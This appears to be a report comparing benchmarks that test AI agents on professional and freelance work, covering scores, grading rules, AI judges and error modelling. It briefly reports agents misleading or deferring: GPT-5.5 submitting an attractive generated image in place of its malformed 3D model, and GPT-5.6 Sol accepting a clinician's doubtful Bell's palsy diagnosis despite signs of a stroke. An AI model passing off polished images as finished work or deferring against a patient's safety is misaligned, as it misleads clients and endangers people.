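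Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, far more often than GDPval's graders. This is weak evidence that their grades were right, because nearly every deliverable failed, and two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree 95% of the time. The follow-up checks are better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues re-examined every deliverable that evaluators had passed, and two of them regraded 50 randomly chosen deliverables and found none that evaluators had wrongly failed. The sample was small, so by their calculation the rate of wrongful failures could still be as high as 5.8%, which is more than twice the best agent's score.

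### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best score has since risen about sixfold, from 2.5% to 15.8%. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, gives July 2026 results for three newer models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The previous record was 4.2%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The other organisation, Scale AI, gives no confidence intervals on its leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. If the 240 projects are a random sample of such work, the 95% interval is roughly 12% to 21% for the 15.8% score and roughly 1% to 5% for the 2.5% score, so the rise is much too large to be chance.

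The scaffolds changed along with the models. In 2025, an AI deliverable cost $2.34 on average to produce, under a cap of $30, and the scaffold for agents that operate a desktop stopped after an hour by default. In the July 2026 round, agents had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs for design, video, audio and 3D work, and a powerful graphics processor where they needed one. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. A second agent inspected each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the second accepted it or the budget ran out.

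The Center for AI Safety reports that this loop improved the deliverables, but it gives no score for an older model in the new setup, so these results don't show how much of the rise from 2.5% is due to better scaffolding. The scaffold can matter. In the first round, GPT-5 completed four projects when it worked through a command line and two when it operated a desktop. The score nearly doubled from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, and that comparison is cleaner because both ran in the same scaffold in July 2026. Forecasters, unlike employers, need to separate improvements in the model from improvements in the software around it, because the gain from going from one hour to 24 and adding a critic happens only once.

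Fable 5's better work still often falls short of what a client would pay for. One task is to make a 3D model and photorealistic renders of an existing engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one. Fable 5's ring looks much better than those of earlier models, but up close the prongs holding the stone are crude and rounded. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures.

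To catch that fake, a grader has to open the 3D file, which current AI judges don't do reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models so that its overall pass rate matched the human one. On the new models, it passed far more work than people did: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables compared with 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's compared with 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. But a forecast such as "15% by the end of the year" could be false when people grade the work and true when an AI judge grades the same work.

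### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 1.7% on the other

Both tests provide a brief and the accompanying files, so missing context can't explain the gap between their results. The choice of professionals can't explain it either. GDPval's experts were chosen for long careers and records of promotion, so if anything they should be harder to match than the Remote Labor Index's freelancers, whose median project costs $200. The standards are also similar on paper, since both headline figures count work that is at least as good as the professional's.

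The length of the projects is unlikely to be what keeps the score low, though it is a more plausible cause. The median project in the Remote Labor Index takes more than twice as long as the median task in GDPval, and in GDPval the models' win rates fall steadily as tasks get longer. Within the Remote Labor Index, however, the success rate stays flat or even rises slightly with the hours the freelancer needed. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly and current models can't do, whereas they finish in minutes some coding work that would take a person hours.

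Some of the difference comes from how the two tests turn verdicts into scores. Suppose a deliverable is plainly worse than the professional's, but one grader in five prefers it anyway. GDPval averages the individual verdicts, so the deliverable counts as 20% of a win. The Remote Labor Index uses a majority vote of three, which the deliverable would pass only about 10% of the time, and Mazeika and colleagues then rechecked everything that passed. Noisy verdicts therefore raise a weak model's score more in GDPval than in the Remote Labor Index. This could explain a gap of some percentage points, but hardly a factor of twenty.

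Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work. GDPval's deliverables are largely documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can produce by writing text and code. In a 3D or video project, the agent has to operate graphical software, then look at or listen to the result and notice what is wrong. The agents of 2025 were bad at this, but they did succeed at freelance projects that resembled office work, such as reports and interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues also widened the gap by removing a category of writing that AI could already do.

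### Sixty thousand ratings from workers

A third study covers many more occupations with much smaller pieces of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) asked workers to rate language models' answers to tasks from their own jobs. The researchers started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept the tasks where GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time. They used GPT-5 to turn each task into scenarios of about 150 words, then kept only those that contained all the necessary information and required only a written answer. Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in at most 700 words, working from a single prompt rather than as agents.

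The raters came from Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants, and needed at least six months' experience in the occupation. They did not know the answers came from AI. Each rated five answers to a scenario on a scale from 1 to 9, by how a manager would see them. The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings, covering 12,078 scenarios from 6,648 tasks.

The same ratings give different pass rates depending on the quality bar. Sixty percent of answers scored at least 7, which means that they were "minimally sufficient" and that the manager could use them without edits. Fewer, 49.7%, scored at least 8, which means that they were also as good as an average worker's. Only 27% got a 9, which means that they were better than an average worker's.

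The title refers to two ways in which AI could take over work. If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, as it does on METR's curve, better models soon go from nearly always failing at day-long tasks to nearly always succeeding, like a wave breaking over one stretch of beach. If success depends little on length, better models improve gradually on short and long tasks alike, as when the tide comes in. Mertens and colleagues found the second pattern. At the minimally sufficient level, their fitted curve is

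log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T),

where T is the time that a person would need, in minutes. The predicted success rate is 67% for a task of 15 minutes, 57% for one of eight hours and 53% for one of forty hours. When they fitted METR's data in the same way, the slope was four times as steep.

The raters estimated the task lengths themselves, almost always after reading the AI's answers, and random errors in those estimates would make the curve flatter. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to produce the whole difference from METR, which they find implausible. The Remote Labor Index supports them, because its success rates are also flat and its hours come from the people who did the work. In GDPval, however, win rates fall as tasks get longer. The relation between length and difficulty therefore seems to vary by field,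 and it does within the MIT data, where the slope is clearly negative for computing and architecture, weaker for business and finance, and indistinguishable from zero for law.

### How a model from 2024 could do half of all day-long tasks

In the March 2026 version of the MIT study, Mertens and colleagues wrote that by the third quarter of 2024 the best models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about a day. METR's chart gives o1, from December 2024, a 50% horizon of 40 minutes. Both can be right, because a "day-long task" means something different in the MIT study. The model reads a scenario with the facts already gathered and writes at most a page or two. When a rater estimates that a task would take a person a day, much of that day may be spent finding information, making calls or working in other software, none of which the model had to do.

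The low bar also contributes. For the second quarter of 2024, the March version puts the 50% point at about three hours for minimally sufficient answers and at nine minutes for answers as good as an average worker's.

The 50% point is also unstable, because the curve is so flat that a small change in success rates moves the crossing a long way. The July version, which has more than three times as many ratings, no longer gives a 50% point. It reports that in the second quarter of 2024 the best models succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. The log-odds at 60% are 0.41, and for these models they fall by 0.31 with every tenfold increase in task length. The curve therefore reaches 50% at about 20 times an hour and a half, or roughly 30 hours, compared with three hours in the March version for the same quarter and the same bar. A change of only about eight percentage points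 in the success rate on tasks of around three hours thus moved the horizon tenfold.

The doubling time has the same weakness. In the July version, the task length at which models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, an even shorter doubling time than METR's. Mertens and colleagues warn that on a nearly flat curve even a trivial improvement would produce a very short doubling time, and they prefer to report success rates. The best models' success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and had passed 70% on 90-minute tasks by the third quarter of 2025. If this pace continued, success rates at the lowest bar would reach 88% to 97% by 2030 for most of the study's tasks, depending on their length. Mertens and colleagues regard this projection as an upper bound.

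### What the scores say about a junior

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | MIT worker ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context supplied | Detailed request and reference files | Client brief and input files | Everything, in about 150 words |
| Quality bar | A grader prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's | Usable without edits; stricter levels for average and superior work |
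| Human comparison | Deliverable by an expert with 14 years' experience on average | Deliverable by an experienced freelancer | None; the rater imagines an average worker |
| Domain | 44 mainly digital occupations | Mostly design, 3D, video, audio and architecture | Text tasks from nearly all kinds of occupation |
| Median length for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours | 2.75 hours |
| Score | 47.6% (best model, 2025) | 2.5% (best agent, October 2025), 15.8% (July 2026) | 60%, 49.7% or 27%, depending on the bar (all models, 2023 to 2025) |

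None of the three studies had junior professionals do the tasks, so none measures junior-level competence directly. GDPval comes closest for office professions. An expert as good as the one who wrote the task would win or tie about half the time, perhaps a little more because of the ties, and Claude Opus 4.1 came near that. First-year staff would presumably lose most comparisons with people who have 14 years' experience, so the model's deliverables were probably already at or above a junior's level in 2025 for the typical GDPval task, which is a few hours long and comes with full instructions. That conclusion is less certain for the longest tasks, where win rates were lower, and it doesn't extend to the rest of the job. A junior at a bank, for example, often has to find out what the manager needs before starting on the spreadsheet.

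The MIT study's middle bar, work as good as an average worker's, is not based on an actual worker's answer, although it sounds like a junior standard. A rater with six months' experience may also set a low standard for average work. The tasks, which call for 700-word answers to prepared scenarios, also differ from the work a bank hires analysts to do.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often a client can hand over a whole project, give no further help and get back something worth paying for. That is a stricter standard than employers set for a junior designer, who shows drafts and gets comments. A senior jeweller could have told Fable 5 to redo the prongs, and the ring might then have passed. So the 15.8% figure probably underestimates what an agent can do under ordinary supervision, and it provides almost no evidence about agents in finance or law.

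To find out how juniors compare, researchers could give GDPval's 220 tasks to people in their first or second year in each occupation and put their deliverables into the same blind comparisons. At the experts' pace, the tasks would take about 1,500 hours, which is less than one analyst works in a year. Grading would take additional time.

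## Finance, law, consulting and healthcare assignments

GDPval's requests average 337 words, and three quarters of its tasks come with at most one reference file. A junior associate is more likely to get two sentences by email and access to a shared drive. Several tests from 2026 imitate this situation in banking, law, consulting and healthcare. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives agents requests that average 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, along with an average of 20 to 26 files, some of them irrelevant. The shortest healthcare request is one sentence long and calls for a short write-up of a case for the next morbidity and mortality meeting, where hospital staff review cases that went badly.

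### How professionals built the tests

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 33 simulated workplaces that investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers built for Mercor, a marketplace for professional talent. For each workplace, a team took roles such as partner, analyst and customer and spent five to ten days on an invented project, emailing each other, doing research and producing spreadsheets and slide decks from scratch. The projects left an average of 166 files per workplace. The experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each profession, that agents could not do without those files.

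Although the projects took days, experts estimated that the tasks take 1.8 hours each on average. Of the 480 tasks, 422 require only a written reply, with no file. In one, the agent has to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio from the share price in the team's valuation model and the earnings in a particular set of accounts. The work is in finding the right two numbers, since the division is trivial.

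*Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces a test from a company that compares AI models. The test's 91 tasks come from four projects, each several weeks long, in data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. The projects contain nearly 2,000 source files, with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of the sources contradict each other. Agents produce financial models, board presentations and similar documents. They start each task without the work they submitted for earlier weeks, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent can continue a project from its own previous output.

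Professionals with first-hand experience of the work wrote 130 tasks for *DAYJOB*, from the data company Surge AI, with 50 in healthcare and 80 in finance. The files contain traps like those in real work folders. In one task, a bank's memo gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%, but the chief financial officer raises it to 5.25% in a later chat message, included as a screenshot.

In *DAYJOB*, task writers estimated that a professional would need an average of 13.6 hours for a healthcare task and 16.6 hours for a finance task. Long tasks raise the healthcare average. The median estimate is 5 to 10 hours, but 32% of the tasks are estimated at 20 hours or more. Nobody timed people doing these tasks. Vidgen and colleagues timed experts on 96 of their own tasks, which took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimate of 1.70. If the *DAYJOB* estimates are too high by the same proportion, the averages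 would drop to about 11 hours for healthcare and 13 for finance.

### From 3% to 24%

The table shows how often the best agent in each test met every criterion of the rubric on a single attempt.

| Test | Files | Time for a professional | Best all-criteria pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 166 per workplace | 1.8 hours | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | Hundreds per task | One step in a project of several weeks | 3% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
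| DAYJOB, healthcare | 20 per task | 13.6 hours | 24.7% (Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026) |
| DAYJOB, finance | 26 per task | 16.6 hours | 23.9% (Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026) |

Scores are much lower on AA-Briefcase than on *DAYJOB*, probably mostly because of the models tested. Fable 5, which passed 3% of AA-Briefcase's tasks, passed only 5.6% of healthcare attempts and 9.0% of finance attempts when Finley and colleagues ran it on *DAYJOB*. Claude Opus 5, from July, scored 8.4% in healthcare and 11.3% in finance, and Opus 5.5 reached 24.7% and 23.9% two months later. Both Opus models ran in the same scaffold with the same judge, so better software around the model can't explain the rise.

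Few models score close to Opus 5.5. Finley and colleagues tested 30 configurations, each a model at a given reasoning setting, and the median one passed 0.6% of healthcare attempts and 2.5% of finance attempts. Ten never passed a healthcare task. Opus 5.5's healthcare score is also uncertain, because there were only 50 healthcare tasks and chance in which tasks were chosen could move the score by up to about 12 points either way. It is safer to say that the best agent fully passes between an eighth and a third of such tasks than that it passes a quarter.

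Artificial Analysis has since tested newer models on AA-Briefcase. In early December 2026, its leaderboard, *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1811, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 1796 and Fable 5.2 at 1781. Elo ratings measure how models perform relative to each other. They show that these models do better than older ones but not how often they meet every criterion, so there is no updated figure to compare with the 3% from June. The scores in *APEX-Agents* are older still. Mercor's leaderboard page, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, describes a set of 240 tasks in 31 workplaces. The original paper had twice as many tasks, so scores from the two sets are hard to compare.

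The people who build such tests also look for tasks that current models fail. Mercor's experts could test a draft task on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and then revise it to make it harder. This is sensible, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. But a low score at launch is then partly a result of how the tasks were developed, and it doesn't measure the share of a profession's work that agents can do.

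### Zeros in finance and law

The hardest of these tests is *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a set of 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The paper discusses what it takes to write tasks that models such as GPT-6 Astra solve less than 20% of the time. When the test launched in November, Opus 5.5 had the best overall score, 12%, and in finance and law "basically every model scores exactly 0". The Turkish technology site Tamindir reports that only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance and that no model did in law (*En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*).

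In the finance tasks, the agent works on a mock deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, according to the business site Under30CEO. It has to find the facts it needs among some 2,000 files, usually within eight hours. Opus 5.5 scored zero on these tasks, but it passed 23.9% of *DAYJOB*'s finance attempts, where it had about 26 files per task, so the zero doesn't mean that it can't do financial work. It could have failed because it had to search so many files or because the tasks themselves were difficult.

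A score of zero also doesn't distinguish a model that nearly finished from one that made no progress. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives partial credit in finance and law in one version of its ranking. In the main version, GPT-6.2 Astra had raised the top score to 19.3% by late November, and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. These scores are averages across eleven fields, so the top score may have risen without any improvement in finance or law.

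Agents pass some legal assignments under strict grading rules. The legal software company Harvey wrote 120 assignments, such as drafting a deposition outline or reviewing a commercial lease, in 24 areas of law. Artificial Analysis runs models on them, and a panel of three AI judges grades each deliverable. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* explains that work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0% on this test, and 20.8% with a larger index of legal sources to search and added instructions for legal research. Artificial Analysis did the testing, but OpenAI is reporting on its own product. If the figures are right, an employer comparing models on legal work also has to compare the sources and instructions the models are given.

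### A share price in cents

In one of *DAYJOB*'s finance tasks, the Caldervane Emerging Markets Fund is a new client, and its first reports are due today. A colleague asks the agent to check the attached pack for anything that should stop the reports from going out as they are, and to write a short memo.

The pack has 13 files, including the firm's rules on which price sources to prefer, price and exchange-rate files from four sources, three reports from the accounting system and two emails. Someone has typed ten share prices into the system by hand, from Bloomberg screens attached to one of the emails. For the company Nerovexa, the screen shows 261.200 ZAr, which means South African cents. The table typed in the email has ZAR, which means rand, and the price went into the system as rand. The price is now a hundred times too high, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million.

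GPT-5.6 Sol found two other problems, both prices that hadn't come from the firm's preferred source. Together they understated the fund's value by $132,000. The agent correctly recommended holding the reports, but it didn't flag the Nerovexa price and wrote, "No other release blocker was identified." A colleague who followed this advice would correct the $132,000 error and then send the client reports that were still wrong by $25.7 million.

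The mistake is dangerous because most of the memo can still be accurate and well argued. To catch it, a reviewer would have to open the Bloomberg screen and notice a lower-case "r", which is roughly the job the agent was given. Treating every odd-looking figure as an error doesn't work either, because another share price in the pack looks odd after a stock split but is correct. A memo that treats the split as a reason to withhold the reports fails the task.

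Finley and colleagues describe other analyses that are internally consistent but start from a wrong input. Grok 4.6 advised a furniture retailer to borrow money for a new store and calculated that the loan would stay within the lender's limit. But the sales forecasts it used added customers' returns to sales for five stores instead of subtracting them. With this corrected, the loan breaks the limit. Qwen 3.8 Max recommended that a company outsource its check printing, based on 2,838 checks a year. But most of those were electronic payments, and the company had printed 138 checks. At that volume, outsourcing costs more than printing in-house.

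### How errors change as models improve

Artificial Analysis found that weaker models most often failed on AA-Briefcase by missing relevant files, handing in something unusable or producing nothing. Stronger models more often left out a requirement, sometimes one they could have found only by combining several files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes this pattern by saying stronger models "fail more quietly". Wrong or unfinished analysis and formatting errors were common among models of every strength.

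These figures are shares of each group's failures. Stronger models overlook fewer requirements than weaker ones, but omissions make up a larger share of their failures because the crude failures are gone. This makes errors harder for a manager to catch before work reaches a client, since a missing point in a tidy memo is easier to overlook than a file that won't open.

Part of the difficulty is the number of files a model must read, which Artificial Analysis worked out for each check. The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt, and about 40% of those that needed five files or more. So search matters, as it did in *WorkWorlds*, but these models also failed nearly half of the checks that required no files beyond the prompt.

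Agents also fail by accepting a request's assumptions. In a *DAYJOB* task, a clinician at an urgent-care centre asks the agent to interpret a patient's lab results before the patient goes home with prednisone, a steroid. The clinician calls the case "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually temporary facial paralysis. But the chart also records slightly slurred speech and neck pain after moving heavy furniture, which could mean a torn artery in the neck. It has no findings on the patient's forehead or whether his eyelids close, which would help rule out a stroke. The rubric requires the agent to challenge the diagnosis, advise against prednisone until someone has ruled out an arterial tear or another acute event, and recommend an urgent transfer to an emergency department that can treat strokes.

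GPT-5.6 Sol noticed that facial weakness with neck pain could have a vascular cause. It then reasoned, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and considered it reasonable to discharge the patient. A Grok model given the same record recommended keeping the patient for emergency evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol had the necessary information and medical knowledge but wasn't ready to contradict the person who gave the assignment. New staff also find this hard, but they can ask whether anyone examined the forehead. *DAYJOB* tells agents to produce their best work without asking for clarification, which removes the easiest way to challenge a bad premise.

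In *DeepFinance*, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found similar failures on longer assignments. The test has 21 private equity and investment banking tasks that take a professional 27.1 hours on average, each with about 19 files and 84 criteria. GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 57.6% of the criteria, though the top four configurations were too close to rank. Leading models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. They also found evidence that should have changed the decision but didn't act on it.

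An agent's answer can be correct but omit something the client needs to know. Surge AI's *DAYJOB: Tax* (2026), an extension with 50 tasks, opens with the case of a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 is better for taxes. An agent correctly answered that on either date she would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would lose the break around the end of August 2027, because it requires her to have lived in the home for two of the previous five years. She didn't know to ask about this deadline, and the omission could be expensive if her planned sale fell through and she sold after that date.

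### Fifty criteria at 97% each

*DAYJOB* counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets every criterion, and the median rubric has 47.5 criteria in healthcare and 57.5 in finance. Suppose an agent has a 97% chance of meeting each of 50 criteria, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all of them is

0.97^50 ≈ 0.22.

An agent with a 97% chance of meeting each criterion would therefore fail almost four attempts in five. At 95% it would pass 8% of the time, and at 99% it would pass 61% of the time. Small gains in accuracy can raise the pass rate sharply, so a jump from 8% to 25% does not necessarily mean a threefold gain in ability.

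The figure of 22% is close to Opus 5.5's actual pass rates. But the score changes that Finley and colleagues report under more lenient rules don't fit the explanation that the agent does nearly perfect work and scores low because the rubrics are long.

| Requirement | 50 independent criteria at 97% | Opus 5.5, healthcare | Opus 5.5, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria met | 22% | 24.7% | 23.9% |
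| At most one criterion missed | 56% | 37.8% | 32.9% |
| At least 90% of criteria met | over 99% | 62.4% | 58.3% |

Opus 5.5 missed more than a tenth of the criteria on 38% of healthcare attempts and 42% of finance attempts. If its errors were scattered at random, nearly every attempt would have met at least 90% of the criteria. Differences in rubric length can't explain so large a gap, so the errors must be clustered. Some tasks are harder than others, and a single wrong input, like the number of checks, can make an attempt fail every criterion that depends on it.

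Correcting a single wrong input may fix many other errors, but the reviewer has to find it first, and proofreading the result line by line won't help if every line follows from the same mistake. Because these errors aren't independent, forecasters also can't calculate next year's pass rate by assuming a slightly better chance of meeting each criterion and raising it to the fiftieth power.

### What strict grading hides

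An employer would rarely reject a deliverable for missing one criterion out of fifty. When Finley and colleagues accepted attempts that met 95% of the criteria, the scores of the top five configurations rose on average by a factor of 2.7 in healthcare and 1.8 in finance. With a 90% threshold, the best agent passes around 60% of the time, as the table shows. In *APEX-Agents*, too, Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on average but fully completed only 24.0% of tasks.

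The agent's value depends on the standard its work must meet. Under the formula that Patwardhan and colleagues used for GDPval, someone who redoes every imperfect finance deliverable saves time only if the review takes less than about four hours (23.9% of 16.6 hours), ignoring the time the agent needs. If meeting 90% of the criteria is good enough, the limit rises to nearly ten hours. An attempt costs only about $11 with Opus 5.5, so whether the agent is worth using depends on the reviewer's time.

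However, a lenient threshold can let harmful deliverables pass. The Caldervane task has 20 criteria, so an attempt can miss one and still pass at 95%. An agent could find the $25.7 million error but advise that the reports can go out once someone confirms whether the price is in cents or rand, without waiting for a correction. It would miss only the criterion about releasing the reports and still pass. *DAYJOB*'s criteria all have the same weight, so no threshold can separate this mistake from a harmless omission.

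A supervisor expects to correct a junior's draft, but a reasonable review might not catch the Nerovexa mistake. A rubric could make a handful of criteria covering such errors disqualifying and require, say, 90% of the rest. Harvey's legal test has one such rule, which cancels all credit for a material hallucination.

### How good are the judges?

Language models do most of the grading in these tests, and even an accurate judge can distort the result when rubrics are long. Vidgen and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, against 747 verdicts by experts who couldn't see its grades, and it agreed with 98.5% of them. It wrongly rejected 1.9% of the criteria that agents had met and wrongly accepted 1.3% of those they had not. It also graded all of the experts' own reference answers correctly. Because Gemini 3 Flash was also the best-scoring agent, Vidgen and colleagues checked for bias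 towards its own work. They found one wrong acceptance among 84 verdicts on that work, about the same rate as for other agents.

A judge of this quality has little effect on the accuracy of scores when each task has four criteria, as in *APEX-Agents*, but would have a large effect with fifty. If it wrongly rejected 1.9% of met criteria, and its mistakes were independent, a flawless deliverable with fifty criteria would get a full pass only 0.981^50 ≈ 38% of the time.

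*DAYJOB*'s judge may well be more accurate than that. It is an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 that can open the files, recalculate figures and inspect a document's appearance, and it must give evidence for every verdict. But Finley and colleagues publish no comparison with human graders. This matters for the top score because Opus 5.5 missed exactly one criterion on about 13% of its healthcare attempts. If the judge was wrong about that criterion, the attempt should have passed. Mistakes in the other direction would have turned near misses into passes. The judge also comes from the same company as the top-scoring model, and without expert grades we can't tell whether that affected the results. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index passed nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did, so checking *DAYJOB*'s judge against expert graders would be worthwhile.

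### No scores for juniors

None of *APEX-Agents*, AA-Briefcase and *DAYJOB* reports how junior professionals perform on the same tasks. Mercor came closest when it had experts do 96 tasks from scratch that they hadn't written or reviewed. They were checking whether the tasks were possible, the rubrics fair and the time estimates accurate, and they found a minor problem in 10% of the tasks. The experts who worked on the test had an average of 12.9 years' experience, so they were no more junior than GDPval's experts.

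People wouldn't score 100% on these tests either. A first-year analyst who met each of 50 criteria 98% of the time, with independent errors, would fully pass 36% of tasks, and one who met each 95% of the time would pass 8%. Opus 5.5 could be behind or ahead of the typical junior. The Caldervane task is built on a mistake that an employee could easily make, since in the story a person typed in the price.

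A fair comparison would also need to let junior professionals work under their normal conditions. *DAYJOB*'s agents can't search the web or ask questions, and a first-year analyst under the same rules would do worse than she would in her normal job. Even with normal conditions, the comparison would cover only part of the job. Mercor surveyed 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers before it wrote its tasks, and they spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their profession. The rest was meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time.

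## Why agents fail whole projects whose parts they can do

In *DAYJOB*'s finance tasks, one wrong input could spoil everything an agent calculated from it. Such errors can spread further in a project made of many connected tasks. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) recreated 32 everyday projects from people of varied backgrounds in a simulated world of 70 web applications and 194 online services. A project can take thousands of steps, and later subtasks depend on decisions, numbers or files from earlier ones. The strongest model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal scaffold and 38.5% with a more developed one, but no agent finished a whole project.

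That last result doesn't show that a project is harder than its parts taken together. If a project had only five subtasks, and an agent had a 38.5% chance of completing each, independently of the others, the agent would finish the project less than 1% of the time (0.385^5 ≈ 0.0085). Over 32 such projects, it would most likely finish none.

Chua's controlled comparison provides better evidence. Agents did some of the subtasks separately, scored by identical criteria, and they did "substantially worse" on the same subtasks inside the complete projects. So agents do the parts of a project less well, in addition to having more of them to get right.

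### Computer work of an hour and a half

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, has 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding the receipts in an email account and on a bank's website, and looking up the employee's details in an earlier report. An email that arrives midway changes the claim, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

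At the benchmark's release in June 2026, the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the workflows and earned 54.8% of the partial credit. The same model scored 83.5% on the previous version of the benchmark, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. Newer models probably do better than 20.6%, because *DAYJOB* scores rose quickly between July and September.

Success rates fell as the workflows got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the workflows that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longer ones. Each length group contains only a fraction of the 108 workflows, so a success rate of zero is weak evidence. An agent with a true success rate of 10% would complete none of 20 workflows about 12% of the time.

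In the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, success didn't fall with the length of the project. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. *OSWorld 2.0* selects workflows that are long because their steps depend on each other, and excludes those that are long through repetition. A freelance project can take many hours without its steps depending on each other in this way.

### A half-life for agents

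Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting Monday's half of the bank's valuation right. If Tuesday's half is equally hard, and the agent can't repair what went wrong on Monday, it delivers a sound valuation 25% of the time. At the University of Oxford, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned this reasoning into a model of METR's results. An agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Its chance of success then halves with each added stretch of a fixed length, the half-life, as in radioactive decay:

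p = (1/2)^(t / h).

Here t is the task length and h is the half-life, which is also the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an employer wants more reliability, the model predicts a shorter horizon, about a third of the 50% horizon for 80% reliability and about a seventieth for 99%.

Ord's model has one adjustable number, while METR's logistic curve has two. Ord judged that his model fitted METR's data roughly as well, though he had not run a formal statistical comparison. The two curves agree closely on short tasks and diverge on long ones. The table shows both curves for Claude Mythos Preview, using a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours. The logistic curve also uses an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

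| Task length for a person | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 91% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 18% | 32% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 0.07% | 12% |

The two curves' predicted success rates differ by a factor of nearly two for a week-long task and more than 150 for a month-long task. METR has too little data on such long tasks to decide between the curves.

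A constant failure rate doesn't fit Mythos Preview well. It would put the model's 80% horizon at 5.2 hours, but METR's estimate is 3.1. Ord had already noticed that a constant rate doesn't fit people well either. They succeeded on about half of METR's hour-and-a-half tasks, so a constant rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. He suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, which would give a junior analyst an advantage that grows with the length of the assignment. The pattern could also arise because the data mix stronger and weaker people, and the stronger ones account for most of the successes on long tasks.

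Ord has since changed his mind about agents. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* quotes his 2026 conclusion that their failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that gets through Monday without a fatal error is less likely to make one on Tuesday. But the same paper proves that a curve of success against task length can't establish this decline, because differences between tasks produce the same shape.

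Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half of all tasks and 40 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 56% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of forty-hour tasks, and nearly all of its forty-hour successes come from the easier half. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would succeed on only about 6% of forty-hour tasks (0.56^5). The failure rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task.

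### How much length itself adds

Ord's model assumes that the parts of a project are no harder than the same parts on their own. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to check this. A tester runs the agent on each stage separately, from a correct starting point, and multiplies the success rates to get a prediction for the whole project. An agent that makes each of four software repairs 80% of the time should make all four about 41% of the time (0.8^4). If it makes all four only 10% of the time, compounding can't account for the shortfall. They express the gap as

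horizon residual = ln(expected success / actual success),

which is ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41 in this example. A residual of zero means that the parts fully predict the whole. A negative one means that the agent does better than its parts suggest, perhaps because it notices and repairs earlier mistakes.

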